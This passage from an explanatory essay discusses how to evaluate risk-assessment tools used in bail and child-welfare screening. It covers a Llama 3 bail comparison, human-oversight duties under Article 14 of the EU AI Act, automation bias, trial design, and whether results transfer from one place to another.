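The same three-way comparison works for any kind of model. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open-source large language model, the same facts the Public Safety Assessment uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3's decisions, like the tool's, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's in every group of defendants they examined.

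Llama 3 is far behind today's models, so this result doesn't show how a current one would do. But the success of Jung and colleagues' two-question rule suggests that better models might help less than expected if they receive only the same short list of facts. It seems more promising to have a language model read the police report or the caller's account, which the tools in this field have mostly ignored.

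That advantage might also change how people and models work together. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of experiments, as Grimon and Mills describe it, suggests that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either one alone when the people have greater expertise in the task and know where their advantage lies. In Colorado, staff knew that the score reflected family history but not the current allegation, so they knew what they could add. If a model reads everything that staff read, that division of work disappears. Its predictions might be more accurate, but staff would find it harder to tell when to trust their own judgement over the model's.

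The evaluation is worth repeating when a more capable model replaces a simple score. The new model may deserve to be followed more often, or staff may stop reading the file carefully and accept its mistakes. The Llama 3 comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, because no judge saw the model's advice.

### A right to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to make high-risk AI safe. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

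These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those rules cover uses such as law enforcement, employment and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. The technical standards meant to help companies comply are mostly unfinished.

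The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, with no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk. On that reading, an agency could not avoid the rules for a bail tool by leaving the final decision to a judge who is free to disagree with it.

The American evidence suggests that a right to override a tool does not reliably predict whether oversight will work. Allegheny County's screeners used overrides to correct faulty scores, but most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

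Article 14 covers the risk that people accept a system's output too readily, but not the risk that they reject good advice. Kentucky's judges set aside most release recommendations, and knowing about automation bias would have given them no reason to reconsider. Lawmakers could still reasonably worry more about people who accept too readily, since an official who always agrees with the system provides no check on it.

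*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law also places much of the responsibility on the wrong party, because a focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add an override button and a warning, but it can't ensure that an agency gives staff ten minutes to read a file, access to the original records, or a supervisor who accepts a well-argued disagreement.

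To check whether their oversight works, agencies could insert deliberately wrong scores into practice cases and count how many of them staff correct. Or they could hide the score in a random share of real cases and compare those decisions with the ones made when staff see it. Article 14 requires neither test, but it is hard to assess whether oversight is effective, as the article requires, without some evidence of this kind.

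### Slow trials and fast-changing tools

Field trials take a long time, so an agency might replace its model before the results arrive. The Colorado trial, for example, ran for 17 months. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method partly solves this problem. It lets an agency use data from an old trial to compare people's decisions with a new model's, but not to predict how people will respond to the new model's advice.

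However, agencies can measure that response quickly because they know each decision as soon as staff make it. Allegheny County's screening staff make more than 80 decisions a day, so in under a month they would handle as many cases as the published Dane County results cover. An agency that hid the score in a small random share of cases after every update would soon see whether decisions had changed, and could wait for outcomes only when they had. It would also need to keep the comparison going in case the effect faded.

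Until there is good evidence that a tool helps, nobody knows whether families or defendants are better off with their scores shown or hidden, and an agency that shows scores in every case from the start may never find out. Once that evidence exists, there is a strong objection that hiding scores is unfair to those who miss out.

### Results from one place may not travel

The Colorado county made decisions in teams and investigated 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Its population was 92% white. Dane County's trial had one judge. Neither result necessarily applies to Chicago or London.

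Reporting results by score band makes it easier to see what might transfer to another county. A second county can check its own mix of scores before it buys a tool. If 10% of its reports were in the high band of the invented example, instead of 20%, the same change in decisions in that band would prevent 0.8 injuries per 1,000 total reports instead of 1.6. The change in decisions is the hardest part to transfer, since it depends on local habits, the default and who is held responsible for mistakes. A short local trial can measure that change, and the county can use estimates from elsewhere for slower outcomes until it has its own.

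### What tests of the model alone are still for

Evaluators still need to test the model itself. If a database query returns zero when it should return six, checking the inputs and recalculating a sample of scores would reveal the fault in days, without putting a child at risk. A field trial would be a more expensive way to find it. Evaluators also need to know whether predictions are less accurate for some groups, which a trial of the whole system may not show if staff quietly correct the errors.

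Testing the model alone is also a sensible first step. If its predictions are as weak as those of Virginia's sentencing tool, the agency can improve or abandon it before asking anyone to use it. A good result is a reason to begin a trial with the people who will use the tool.
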